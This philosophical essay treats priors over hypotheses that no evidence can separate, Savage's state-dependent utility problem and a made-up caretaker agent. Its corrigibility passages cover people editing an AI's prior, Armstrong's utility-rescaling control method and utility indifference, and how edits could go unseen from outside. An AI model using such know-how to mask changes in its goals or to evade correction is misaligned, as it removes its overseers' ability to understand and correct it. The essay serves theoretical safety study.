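# Agents that care about facts no evidence can settle, and why they resist changes to their priors

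## Background: hypotheses that no observation can tell apart

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give every possible observation the same probability under every course of action. No evidence can favour one over the other, so someone who starts out thinking one is more likely will never observe anything that gives them a reason to change their mind. For example, Isaac Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest, as Newton believed, or moving at constant speed in some direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce theories that no possible evidence could distinguish.

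Nobody's plans depend on which objects are at absolute rest, and an agent can usually ignore questions like this that no observation can settle, unless its preferences depend on the answer. An agent that wants to benefit whichever creatures have feelings, but can't observe which ones do, has to act on a guess it held before it saw any evidence. Experience will never improve that guess, so someone who dislikes what the agent does may want to change the guess directly. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in whether an agent would allow this, because they want artificial agents to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction from the people responsible for them.

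### Agents, beliefs and utilities

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on beliefs and preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the usual model. The agent assigns probabilities to states, where a state is a full specification of the facts it is unsure about. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. If a ticket is worth 10 when a fair die lands on six and nothing otherwise, its expected utility is 10/6, or about 1.7. The agent would prefer the ticket to a sure 1 but would swap it for a sure 2.

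An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Its posterior is the set of probabilities it gets by updating the prior on evidence with Bayes' rule. *Exploration Potential* (2016), a paper on learning agents, calculates each hypothesis's posterior by multiplying its prior by the probability of everything seen so far under that hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. Philosophers call this conditionalization, and Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, counts it among the central norms of Bayesian epistemology.

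An agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. The coin lands heads. That result has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and one half if it is fair, so the odds on "two-headed" go from 1:1 to 2:1. The factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. An observation changes the odds only through this ratio, so if the ratio is 1, the agent learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

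Real people fit the model badly. They ignore base rates, forget things and overlook options. In the textbook's example, even a robot with opinions on only 50 independent propositions would need to store probabilities for 2⁵⁰ combinations of them, more than a quadrillion. The model also doesn't require an agent to calculate anything, only to choose as if it had. This idealisation is useful here because if an agent in the model fails to learn something, sloppy reasoning can't be the cause.

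### Why the odds never move

An agent acts, receives an observation from its environment, and acts again. The sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, is a history, and a policy gives the probability of each next action after each history. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, defines two environments as equivalent when, for every policy and every history, each continuation of the history has the same probability in both. An agent in one of them cannot work out which one it is in, whatever actions it takes.

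It takes only a few lines to get from this definition to odds that never change. Write h for a history, π for the policy and H for a hypothesis. The probability of the history splits into two factors:

P(h | H, π) = Π(h) × L(h | H)

Π(h) is the product of the probabilities with which the policy picked each action. L(h | H) is the product of the probabilities that H gives to each observation in light of what came before it. The policy's factor is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares two of them:

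P(H₁ | h) / P(H₂ | h) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × L(h | H₁) / L(h | H₂)

If H₁ and H₂ are equivalent, the last ratio is 1 for every history that can occur. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds after any number of observations. Murjani and Patel (2026) state this as a theorem on "frozen posterior odds" in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. Their proof is one line long, and they also checked it in the proof assistant Lean. They add that, within a single run, frozen odds look just like slow learning.

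Evidence can change the probabilities of two equivalent hypotheses, but not the odds between them. Suppose an agent gives 0.3 to H₁, 0.2 to H₂ and 0.5 to a third hypothesis, and then sees something that refutes the third. Its probabilities for H₁ and H₂ rise to 0.6 and 0.4, but the odds stay at 3:2. If H₁ and H₂ are the only candidates, their probabilities can't change either.

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that two theories with identical consequences can still differ in how well the evidence supports them, for instance because one of them follows from a broader theory that has done well elsewhere. This is surely right about scientific theories considered individually. But a history in the sense above contains everything the agent ever sees, including any evidence for the broader theory. Two equivalent hypotheses make that whole history equally likely, so a preference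 for the better-connected one must come from the prior.

A more serious limit is that the definition concerns one agent on its own. In essence, Armstrong's example is an agent that may pull one of two levers, once, and each lever gives one of two results with equal chance. In one environment each lever has its own hidden coin, while in another a single hidden coin gives both levers the same result. The environments are equivalent because, whichever lever the agent pulls, it sees either result with equal chance and then observes nothing more. But two agents facing the same hidden coins could pull different levers and compare results, and a mismatch would rule out the single coin. Armstrong uses the term "counterfactual equivalence" for the stricter relation between environments that even this comparison could not tell apart.

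### Three kinds of equivalence

Evidence can fail to separate two hypotheses for quite different reasons, and it depends on the reason whether the odds might one day move.

Newton's absolute rest is a case of equivalence in principle. If his theory is true, no further action or new instrument could distinguish absolute rest from motion at a constant velocity.

Sometimes, though, an agent could gather evidence that would distinguish two hypotheses but doesn't. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a lane for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner never learns whether lateness persists into the next period, though a single shipment in that period would be enough to find out. Their formal example is a maze with two actions, waiting and running. On one hypothesis, running to the end reveals a left or right cue that matches the first thing the agent saw; on the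 other, the result is a coin flip. An agent that always waits sees fair coin flips either way, so its odds stay at the prior forever. An agent that first sees "left", then runs and sees "right", has refuted the first hypothesis, which gave that sequence probability 0 while the other gave it 1/4. This is equivalence by choice, in which two hypotheses agree on every history that the agent's own policy can produce but disagree on others. Some agents have reason to keep themselves ignorant in this way, but they could end that ignorance by acting differently.

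Two hypotheses can also be equivalent only relative to present instruments. The wave and particle theories of light both explained refraction, and Tulodziecki notes in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that almost a hundred years passed before an experiment could distinguish them. Laudan and Leplin build their main argument on cases like this one. What people can observe changes as they develop new methods, so a judgment that two theories are equivalent holds only relative to the science of the day. In the terms used above, a new instrument enlarges the set of possible histories, and two hypotheses that agreed on all the old histories may disagree on some of the new ones.

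Tulodziecki doubts that the distinction between temporary and permanent ties is very useful, because a determined defender can always revise the losing theory's background assumptions to fit each new experiment. But for a Bayesian agent, the revised theory is a new hypothesis with its own prior, which was presumably small if the theory needs conspiracies or mirrors that don't work as expected. The evidence has still distinguished between the original two theories, so the agent has learned something.

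### Where the usual examples fall

The standard example of two hypotheses that are equivalent in principle is that our world is a perfect computer simulation and that the same world is unsimulated. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that any evidence against being in a perfect simulation could itself be simulated. This argument doesn't cover imperfect simulations. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) worked out that if the universe ran on a cubic grid, the highest-energy cosmic rays could favour some directions over others, in a pattern that reflects the grid. The hypothesis that we live in a simulation with that flaw is testable, so it is at most equivalent to its rival with present instruments. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) adds that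 a simulation's owners could reveal themselves whenever they liked. If a simulation hypothesis gives some probability to such a message, each year without one counts slightly against that hypothesis, so the two hypotheses are truly equivalent only if the simulators are certain never to interfere.

Some philosophers reply that a simulated person wouldn't have our evidence, because someone at a real desk has the desk as evidence and the simulated person has no desk. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers that whether we have the desk as evidence is part of what we are trying to find out. His answer seems right for present purposes, because an observation here is something a policy can respond to, and a person and a perfect duplicate respond in the same way.

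Ordinary reasoners can and do change their minds through argument alone about hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) concludes that a simulated universe is logically impossible, because physical reality contains truths that no algorithm can reproduce. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable statements limit what anyone can know about the universe, not what the universe can compute. Neither paper appeals to an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently. An ideal agent would learn nothing from the exchange, because it is already certain of whatever its evidence entails.

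It is harder to say whether evidence could settle which beings have experiences, partly because behaviour isn't enough to tell. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) considers swapping one physical system for another that gives all the same reports, such as a network with feedback loops for one in which signals only run forwards. The swap can change what a theory of consciousness implies about the system's experience without changing the data scientists would use to check the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes the same point about integrated information theory, on which experience depends on how a system's parts act on one another. Two systems can match in all their inputs and outputs but differ in integrated information. Someone who opened up both systems would see the difference in wiring, but not whether that difference affects experience.

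Researchers disagree about how much this leaves open. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines indicators from many theories and finds that together they count against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though on some perspectives the evidence goes the other way. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, thinks that the evidence doesn't support a verdict on artificial systems in either direction, and told the University of Cambridge that at best "we're an intellectual revolution away" from a workable test. But McClelland is only a "hard-ish" agnostic, and the remark leaves room for such a test in the future. Nobody has shown whether the hypotheses are equivalent in principle or only with present instruments. Indicators help an agent that already trusts some theories more than others, but they help much less with two hypotheses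 that agree about all the wiring and behaviour and differ only over which of it carries experience.

Events after an agent's end are a clearer case. In Armstrong's version of the definition for this case, two environments are m-equivalent if an agent cannot tell them apart in its first m turns. If m is the agent's lifetime, hypotheses that differ only about what happens later are equivalent in principle for that agent, even if others live to observe the difference. The discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, an essay on decision theory, includes an agent that never eats apples because it expects a reward after death for avoiding them. An agent lacks evidence only about the parts of the future that are unconnected to the present. A charity's record, for example, is decent evidence of how it will spend a bequest.

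### The caretaker

In a made-up example, a caretaker looks after red devices and blue devices and has one unit of power a day, which it can give to one colour or the other. Exactly one colour of device has experiences. By stipulation, no observation can show which, even in principle, and even if the caretaker measures or dismantles the devices. Giving power to the red devices is worth 10 if they have experiences, giving it to the blue devices is worth 8 if they have experiences, and giving it to devices without experiences is worth 0. The caretaker's prior assigns a probability of 0.6 that the red devices are the ones with experiences.

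| Action | If red feels (0.6) | If blue feels (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power red | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Power blue | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

The caretaker powers red. The two options tie when 10p = 8(1 − p), where p is the probability that red feels. This gives p = 4/9, or about 0.44. If p is higher than that, it powers red, and if p is lower, it powers blue.

The caretaker cares about the devices themselves and never observes the utilities in the table. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns from rewards that it observes. Armstrong treats reward as an observation, as do Murjani and Patel. A caretaker that observed its utility as a reward would see 10 or 0 on the first evening and know which kind of device feels.

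A single observation twice as probable if blue feels as if red feels would change the caretaker's decision. It would move the odds on red from 3:2 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, and the caretaker would power blue. But every observation the caretaker can make has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after a thousand days it still gives red a probability of 0.6 and still powers red. A second caretaker with the same utilities and a prior of 0.4 on red would power blue for those thousand days, with expected utilities of 4.8 for blue and 4 for red, and neither caretaker could ever show the other a reason to switch.

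One might object to the 0.6. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi accepts reading an ordinary probability as the odds at which one would bet, but declines to give any number for being in a simulation, where it isn't clear what the bet would be or where it would pay out. A bet on which devices feel could never pay out in any way the caretaker would notice. But even a caretaker who refuses to name a number has to choose where to send the power every day, and an agent with these utilities sends it to red if its probability is above 4/9.

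Now suppose that the person who installed the caretaker comes to favour blue and wants to change the caretaker's 0.6 to 0.4. This would be a prior edit, which is a change someone makes to an agent's prior directly rather than by showing it evidence. No observation supports or counts against the edit.

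## Theorems about choice: one pattern of behaviour fits many pairs of belief and utility

Anyone who wants to edit the caretaker's prior from 0.6 to 0.4 has to know that it is 0.6. The example stipulated this value, but an observer of a real agent may have only its behaviour to go on. Here, that behaviour is a machine powering the red devices every day. Decision theorists have a famous theorem for deriving probabilities from choices, but it relies on an assumption that no choice could test.

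### From bets to probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard derivation in 1954. As Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Savage starts from a person's ranking of acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. The ranking must cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including very artificial ones, and satisfy a list of axioms.

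Probabilities come from one kind of act, the bet. Suppose someone would rather win £100 if it rains tomorrow than win £100 if a certain horse wins a race. Savage takes this to mean that they think rain is more likely. One axiom says that this preference must stay the same if the prize changes to £10 or a bicycle. Bets then rank all events from least to most likely. To turn the ranking into numbers, Savage assumes that states can be divided as finely as one likes, for instance by the results of a long series of coin tosses. If rain ranks between 30 and 31 of 100 equally likely slices, its probability lies between 0.30 and 0.31, and finer slices narrow this down further. The theorem concludes that there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u (up to the choice of zero and unit), such that the person ranks each act f by

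Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over all states s and f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to derive probabilities from choices, by letting outcomes be lottery tickets with known chances. If someone is indifferent between receiving a prize if it rains and holding a ticket with a 0.3 chance of the same prize, then their probability for rain is 0.3. This method works even with only a few states.

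Both derivations use a utility function, u(f(s)), that depends only on the outcome, not on the state in which it arrives. Economists call this state-independent utility, and it means that £100 is worth as much to a person in the rain as in the sun. Without this assumption, a preference for betting on rain might only show that the person has more use for money when it rains. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state independence a "convention" that the axioms don't imply.

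People often miss that the axioms don't require state-independent utilities, because some of them look as if they do. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) distinguishes state-independent preferences from state-independent utilities. The axioms can require a person to prefer more money to less in every state and to order bets the same way whatever the prize, and a person's choices can violate those requirements. But someone who meets them all might still value every sum of money twice as much in one state as in another.

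### The surgeon and his wife

Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987 with Savage's reply. Aumann's example is a Mr Smith, whose wife is gravely ill. In Baccelli's version, she faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. But Smith's life would be very different if she died, and money might then be worth more to him, or less.

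Savage replied, as Tsakas quotes him, that "the problem is serious", but that he would put up with it until someone found a better approach.

With some versions of Smith, the decision theorist can see from his choices that something is wrong. In one of Baccelli's examples, Smith thinks success and failure equally likely, and a sum of x pounds is worth x to him if his wife lives but only √x if she dies. He is offered a choice between a bet on failure and a bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of £100, the bet on the event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on the event. With a prize of £9, the two are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on failure. His preference depends on the prize, which breaks Savage's axiom. Baccelli's "ascetic" Smith, who would come to dislike money as a widower, breaks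 a different axiom by preferring a bet that cannot win to a bet on the operation failing.

The dangerous case is one where Smith's choices satisfy all the axioms. Suppose he thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and he values any sum of money at its face value if she lives and at half that if she dies. He is then indifferent between £100 if she lives and £200 if she dies. The decision theorist, who assumes that a pound is worth the same to Smith either way, concludes that he gives her death a probability of 1/3, when he actually gives it 1/2. His wife may decide whether to have the operation based on this number.

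Tsakas has a similar example with an insurance policy. A woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference implies that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, her indifference implies a probability of about 0.82.

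Treating £100 with a wife and £100 as a widower as different outcomes would make utility depend only on outcomes, but it creates a problem for Savage's derivation, which needs acts that attach every outcome to every state. Smith would have to say how much he would like to be a widower in the state where his wife survives. The caretaker would face the same kind of question about giving power to a red device that feels, in the state where red devices don't feel.

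### The theorem and its proof

Smith's case is one instance of a general result. Others had noticed it earlier, but the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane stressed it in 1990. Take an agent with prior P and utility u, and let Q be any other prior with the same support, meaning that it gives positive probability to the same states. In each state s, multiply the agent's utility by P(s)/Q(s). Then the agent with prior Q and the new utilities makes all the same choices. The proof takes two lines:

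Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(f(s))

The left side is the old expected utility of act f, and the right side is the new one. They are equal for every act, so the ranking of acts is the same.

Schervish and colleagues illustrate this with currencies, in an example that Baccelli retells. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if an event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. That suggests they give the event a probability of 1/2. But suppose a dollar buys one euro if the event happens and only half a euro if it doesn't. A euro is then worth one dollar if the event happens and two if it doesn't, so the same person would want twice as many euros for a bet on the event as for a bet against it. A researcher who pays in euros and treats the euro as the stable unit will conclude that the person gives the event a probability of 1/3, even though nothing about the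 person has changed.

For the caretaker, the theorem gives results like these:

| Prior that red feels | Worth of powering red if red feels | Worth of powering blue if blue feels | Expected utility of red | Expected utility of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6.4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 5.33 | 6 | 3.2 |

The caretaker in the last row thinks the blue devices are probably the ones with feelings. It powers the red ones anyway, because it would value their feelings so highly if they had any.

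The theorem also applies to observable facts, and it still holds when the agent can learn. An observation multiplies both agents' priors by the same likelihoods, so if their products of probability and utility match before the evidence, they match afterwards. Three caretakers who could investigate the devices would still agree about what to do at every stage, although their posteriors would differ.

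Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms can be given the same prior, with equal probability for every state, however differently the agents behave. Choices don't even settle which states an agent considers possible. In an example from Baccelli's earlier paper, an expert on a foreign election believes that a certain candidate will win, but finds the prospect so awful that no prize would matter to her if he did. She therefore won't bet anything on him, and her bets are the same as those of someone who is sure he will lose.

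Choices reveal more about an agent's desires than about its beliefs. The multiplier P(s)/Q(s) is always positive, so the rescaled agent keeps the same preferences between outcomes and the same attitude to risk within each state that it gives positive probability. But an observer can't tell from choices how strongly the agent feels in one state compared with another, because a larger stake and a higher probability have the same effect.

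### Effective utility

When hypotheses are observationally equivalent, an observer can go further and drop the belief altogether. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be equivalent hypotheses with prior probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Let x be a complete observable history and let u(x, Hᵢ) be its utility if Hᵢ is true. The expected utility of a policy π is

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ P(x | π, Hᵢ) × u(x, Hᵢ)

The hypotheses are equivalent, so P(x | π, Hᵢ) is the same for all of them and comes out of the sum as P(x | π). This leaves

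Σₓ P(x | π) × [Σᵢ wᵢ × u(x, Hᵢ)]

The part in square brackets is the agent's effective utility, which is its utility averaged over unobservable facts using its own probabilities. It depends only on observable events. If there are other hypotheses that evidence could rule out, the weights become posteriors, P(Hᵢ | x), but evidence still never changes the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses.

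The caretaker's effective utility is 6 for a day on which red gets the power and 3.2 for a day on which blue does. A simpler machine that had no opinion about feelings and just valued powering red at 6 and powering blue at 3.2 would always behave identically, because the caretaker has no way to investigate its question about feelings. If it could, it would have a reason to find out more and the simpler machine wouldn't, so the two would behave differently. Cases like the caretaker's may be common if human values are mostly about things that people infer and never observe, as some researchers claim.

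Changing the caretaker's prior to 0.4 changes its effective utility to 4 for red and 4.8 for blue. Editing the simple machine's tastes to 4 and 4.8 would have the same result. This makes it hard to judge from outside whether an agent's goals are stable. The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* notes that when a person's behaviour changes, it isn't obvious whether their values or their beliefs have changed. An observer would have the same difficulty if the caretaker switched to blue, but could at least rule out the usual explanation, that it had learned something about which devices feel.

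### Changing behaviour without touching the belief

Armstrong, whose definition of equivalent environments appeared earlier, proposed using the theorem as a tool for controlling AI. His post *Utility vs Probability* (2015) considers an AI that is choosing between two actions, α and ω, and an event X that it can't affect. Its designers want it to act as if the odds of X were twice what it thinks. They could give it a false belief, but Armstrong worries that false beliefs may not be stable. Write d(X) for how much better α is than ω if X happens, and d(¬X) for how much better it is if X doesn't happen. The AI's expected gain from choosing α is

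P(X) × d(X) + P(¬X) × d(¬X)

Doubling the odds of X doubles the first term relative to the second. Doubling the utility of everything that happens in X-worlds has the same effect without changing the AI's beliefs.

The caretaker's installer could use this method. Moving the odds on red from 3:2 to 2:3 means multiplying them by 4/9. The installer can instead leave the prior at 0.6 and multiply the worth of powering red by 4/9, from 10 to about 4.44. Powering red then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4.44, or about 2.67, and powering blue still has 3.2, so the caretaker powers blue but still thinks that red probably feels.

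Multiplying by zero makes the AI act as if X were impossible. Armstrong treats utility indifference as a special case of this rescaling. In utility indifference, designers compensate an agent so that it expects equal utility whether or not they correct it. Adding 100 to the utility of everything in X-worlds has no effect on an AI that can't influence X, but it gives any other AI a strong reason to bring X about. To prevent this, Armstrong chooses the added constant so that the AI expects equal utility with and without X. This requires access to the AI's own probabilities, and new information can make the expected utilities unequal again. If X is a coin landing heads and the AI learns that someone it dislikes has bet on heads, it will start to prefer tails. These problems don't arise for the caretaker, because it can't influence which devices feel.

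A LessWrong commenter on *Utility vs Probability* asked why changing an AI's utility should be safe and changing its probabilities dangerous when both lead to the same behaviour in every case. Armstrong admitted that his real reason was that every proposal he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He then suggested that someone who changes one probability has to adjust many others to keep them consistent, while a change in utility is automatically consistent. The commenter answered that doubling the probability of every world in which X is true keeps everything consistent, and is just what evidence for X would do. The commenter seems to be right about behaviour, but Armstrong's method of changing the utility has an advantage if people also ask the AI what it believes, because its honest answer will still reflect the evidence.

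### Which changes can copy which

A reply to Armstrong's post covers the general question of when a change in belief can substitute for a change in utility, and vice versa. Its model has n possible worlds, m outcomes and two actions. The agent sees some evidence about which world it is in, chooses an action and gets an outcome. Unlike in Armstrong's post, utility depends only on the outcome, so each outcome has the same utility in every world.

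Each of the n worlds has a prior probability and an expected utility gain from choosing action 1 over action 0. Multiplying the two for each world gives a list of n numbers. When the agent gets evidence, it multiplies each number by the likelihood of that evidence in that world, and takes action 1 if the total is positive. The list therefore determines how the agent responds to any evidence, so two agents with the same list always behave alike.

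Copying a change of belief means finding new utilities that restore the old list under the new prior, or give the new list under the old prior. This is usually possible if neither prior rules out worlds that the other allows and there are enough different outcomes whose utilities can be adjusted. According to the reply, this should hold in practice because possible worlds will outnumber outcomes. That seems backwards, because there is one equation for each world and one adjustable number for each outcome, so outcomes need to outnumber worlds.

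To see how a copy can fail, suppose the caretaker cares only about whether a device with feelings gets power, which is worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a prior of 0.4 on red, it powers blue when it can power only one colour, and powers both when it has enough power. If the prior is kept at 0.6, no change to those two utilities can reproduce both choices. The caretaker will power blue alone only if it would rather devices with feelings went without, and in that case it will refuse to power both colours when it can.

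Reproducing the effect of a change in utility by changing only the agent's beliefs is even harder. If the old and new utilities favour different actions in some world, no change of prior can do it, because multiplying by a positive probability can't turn a gain into a loss. If the agent learned it was in that world, its choice would reveal which utilities it had.

The reply mentions an exception for observationally equivalent worlds but doesn't work it out. An agent never gets evidence that singles out one of two such worlds, so only the sum of their two entries in the list affects what it does. In the caretaker example, suppose powering red is a gain of 10 in one world and a loss of 8 in the other. If the prior on the first world is p, the sum is 10p − 8(1 − p), which can be anything between −8 and 10 depending on p.

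This range is wide enough to include opposite values. Take a spiteful caretaker, for which powering red is worth −10 if red feels and powering blue is worth −8 if blue feels. With a prior of 0.6 on red, its expected utilities are −6 for red and −3.2 for blue, so it prefers blue by 2.8. A kind caretaker with the original values of 10 and 8 also prefers blue by 2.8 if its prior on red is about 0.29. The spiteful caretaker wants to deprive devices that feel and thinks that red ones do, while the kind one wants to help them and thinks that blue ones do. If they could find out which devices feel, they would make opposite choices. Since they can't, both power blue for as long as they run. Adding the option to leave the power unused might tell them apart, because the spiteful caretaker would choose it.

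Another LessWrong commenter had asked Armstrong whether people could misuse his construction to describe anyone with different values as having false beliefs, and then "rectify" them. Armstrong answered that it would be hard to turn someone who maximises a complicated utility function into someone who minimises it without redefining the whole universe. That is a good answer for ordinary questions, but if evidence can't settle the question and the agent has few enough actions to choose from, changing one number in the prior is enough to turn a maximiser into a minimiser.

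### Rotating probability into utility

Savage's framework separates states, acts and outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory without this division, in which the agent assigns a probability and an expected utility to every event, including its own actions. In their theory, the probabilities wouldn't be unique even if one could establish that utility is state-independent.

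Abram Demski explains this geometrically in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. He represents each event as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability P and whose vertical part is Q, its probability times its expected utility. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The expected utility of an event is Q/P, the slope of its arrow. Rotating all the arrows slightly by the same angle changes the events' probabilities and utilities. As long as no arrow turns past the vertical, steeper arrows stay steeper, so the agent ranks events exactly as before.

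In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and is in one of two equally probable worlds. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In the second, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a village worth 0.5. Going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25. If each combination of path and world has a probability of 1/4, rotating the picture by 30 degrees changes the expected utilities to about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the path and the world were independent before the rotation, and now going left raises the probability of being in the second world from 0.5 to about 0.75.

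That correlation is very odd, and one commenter objected that a traveller who knows that the worlds don't depend on the choice of path should rule it out. Demski accepts that Savage's axioms exclude the rotation but considers this a cheat. If there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad prospects, the probabilities are fixed, because any rotation would push some arrow past the vertical.

Financial traders do something similar for convenience. They often price assets with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give losses a higher chance than the traders think they have, and then treat a dollar as equally valuable whether markets rise or fall. This produces the same prices as combining the probabilities they believe with a dislike of risk. The traders know which probabilities they believe, but an outsider who saw only the prices wouldn't.

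### A prior as a measure of caring

If behaviour can't separate probability from utility, a prior may not be purely a matter of belief. The cryptographer Wei Dai explores this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which considers four interpretations of the weights an agent puts on possible worlds. The weights could be beliefs about which world is real. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or measures of how real each world is. Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation, that all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much the agent cares about each.

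Dai's reason is that every prior looks arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent the total ignorance of an agent that hasn't observed anything yet, but it has to consist of particular numbers. Some theorists favour a prior that gives higher probability to worlds that a short computer program could generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a totally ignorant agent has no reason to choose one language over another. An arbitrary belief seems like a mistake, whereas people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai had already noticed in 2004 that someone who became certain that all mathematically possible worlds exist could go on behaving exactly as before, by caring about each world in proportion to the probability they used to give it.

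Commenters on Dai's post raised the problem of wishful thinking. If no world is more real than another, why not care only about worlds in which everything turns out well? Dai answered that people don't choose what to care about, just as they don't decide to be infinitely pleased with everything. Someone who received conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't start spending their savings on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about some worlds than others. A better objection from the comments was that wishing doesn't work. People who expect money to appear in their bank account find that it doesn't, and such experience seems to show that some priors are wrong as well as unattractive.

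This objection doesn't apply to observationally equivalent hypotheses, because someone who favours the wrong one will never have better or worse experiences as a result. Dai's reading is therefore most plausible for the priors at issue here. But it requires that all the possible worlds exist. If there is only one world, and only blue devices feel in it, then a caretaker that "cares 0.6" about the world in which red devices feel cares about a world that doesn't exist, and the power it gives to red devices benefits nobody. Someone who believes in a single world has good reason to call that a mistake, even if the caretaker could never discover it.

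### Belief as a psychological state

The rival view is that a belief is a real state of the agent, which choices only partly reveal. Tsakas takes this view for most of his paper, treating an "actual belief" as real but not directly observable. This view fits Mrs Smith's situation well, because she wants to know what her husband thinks will happen, and a number that mixes his opinion of the operation with his feelings about widowhood is no use to her. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, Robert Nau argues that this kind of probability makes sense only as a primitive that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Others have tried to infer this probability from richer data than Savage allowed.

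Beliefs also have uses that degrees of caring don't obviously have. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* asks why someone with an idea for a company shouldn't replace their belief in a 10% chance of making $9 billion with a more comforting belief in a 90% chance of making $1 billion, since the expected profit is the same. One answer is that the change would distort their other probabilities and stop them from using evidence in the normal way. It is also easier to learn accurate probabilities and accurate utilities separately than to learn the right combination of the two. These are good reasons for an agent to keep a separate record of what it thinks is true, but they are much weaker for equivalent hypotheses, because no evidence can show which probabilities are accurate. The only remaining reason is consistency with the agent's other beliefs, such as its views on what feelings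 depend on.

Dai wonders in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* whether the separation between beliefs and values might be an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this is likely. Whether an artificial agent has this separation depends on how the agent works inside. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes two approaches. One infers "as-if" beliefs from behaviour alone, and the other interprets the agent's internal states as beliefs and requires the interpretation to stay consistent over time. This requirement constrains beliefs that change with evidence, but it does little to pin down the caretaker's belief about the devices, which never changes and could be 0.6 or 0.5 every day without inconsistency.

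Giving the caretaker a new goal would reveal more. Suppose it stores its prior and its utilities separately, and the installer adds a reward of 1 for putting a sticker on whichever colour feels. The caretaker with a prior of 0.6 puts the sticker on red. The one with a prior of 0.4 and values of 15 and 5.33 puts it on blue, although the two had made identical choices about power until then. The simple machine that just likes powering red has no basis for choosing where to put it. So in an agent built like this, the prior is a belief in the ordinary sense, because the agent can use it for purposes unrelated to its original goal. An observer who sees only the sticker still has to assume that the new reward is worth 1 in both states.

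## Measuring belief: what each method must be able to observe

Suppose the installer sets the caretaker's prior on red to 0.4. If the prior was 0.6, the caretaker will switch to powering blue. A caretaker with a prior of 0.4 and values of 15 and 5.33 has behaved identically so far, but it already has the prior the installer wants, so it will keep powering red.

An installer who only wanted to change the caretakers' behaviour wouldn't need to know their priors. Multiplying the odds on red by 4/9 switches both caretakers to blue, whatever their priors were. Some decision theorists also do without a separate prior. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, treat only the product of probability and utility in each state as meaningful, and show that an agent can still update on new information. The product is enough to predict choices, but Mrs Smith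 can't use it to work out what her husband thinks her chances are.

Other theorists have tried to split the product, always by adding information that ordinary bets don't provide. Their methods differ, but most depend on observing something that the caretaker never gets to observe.

### Choices under changed probabilities

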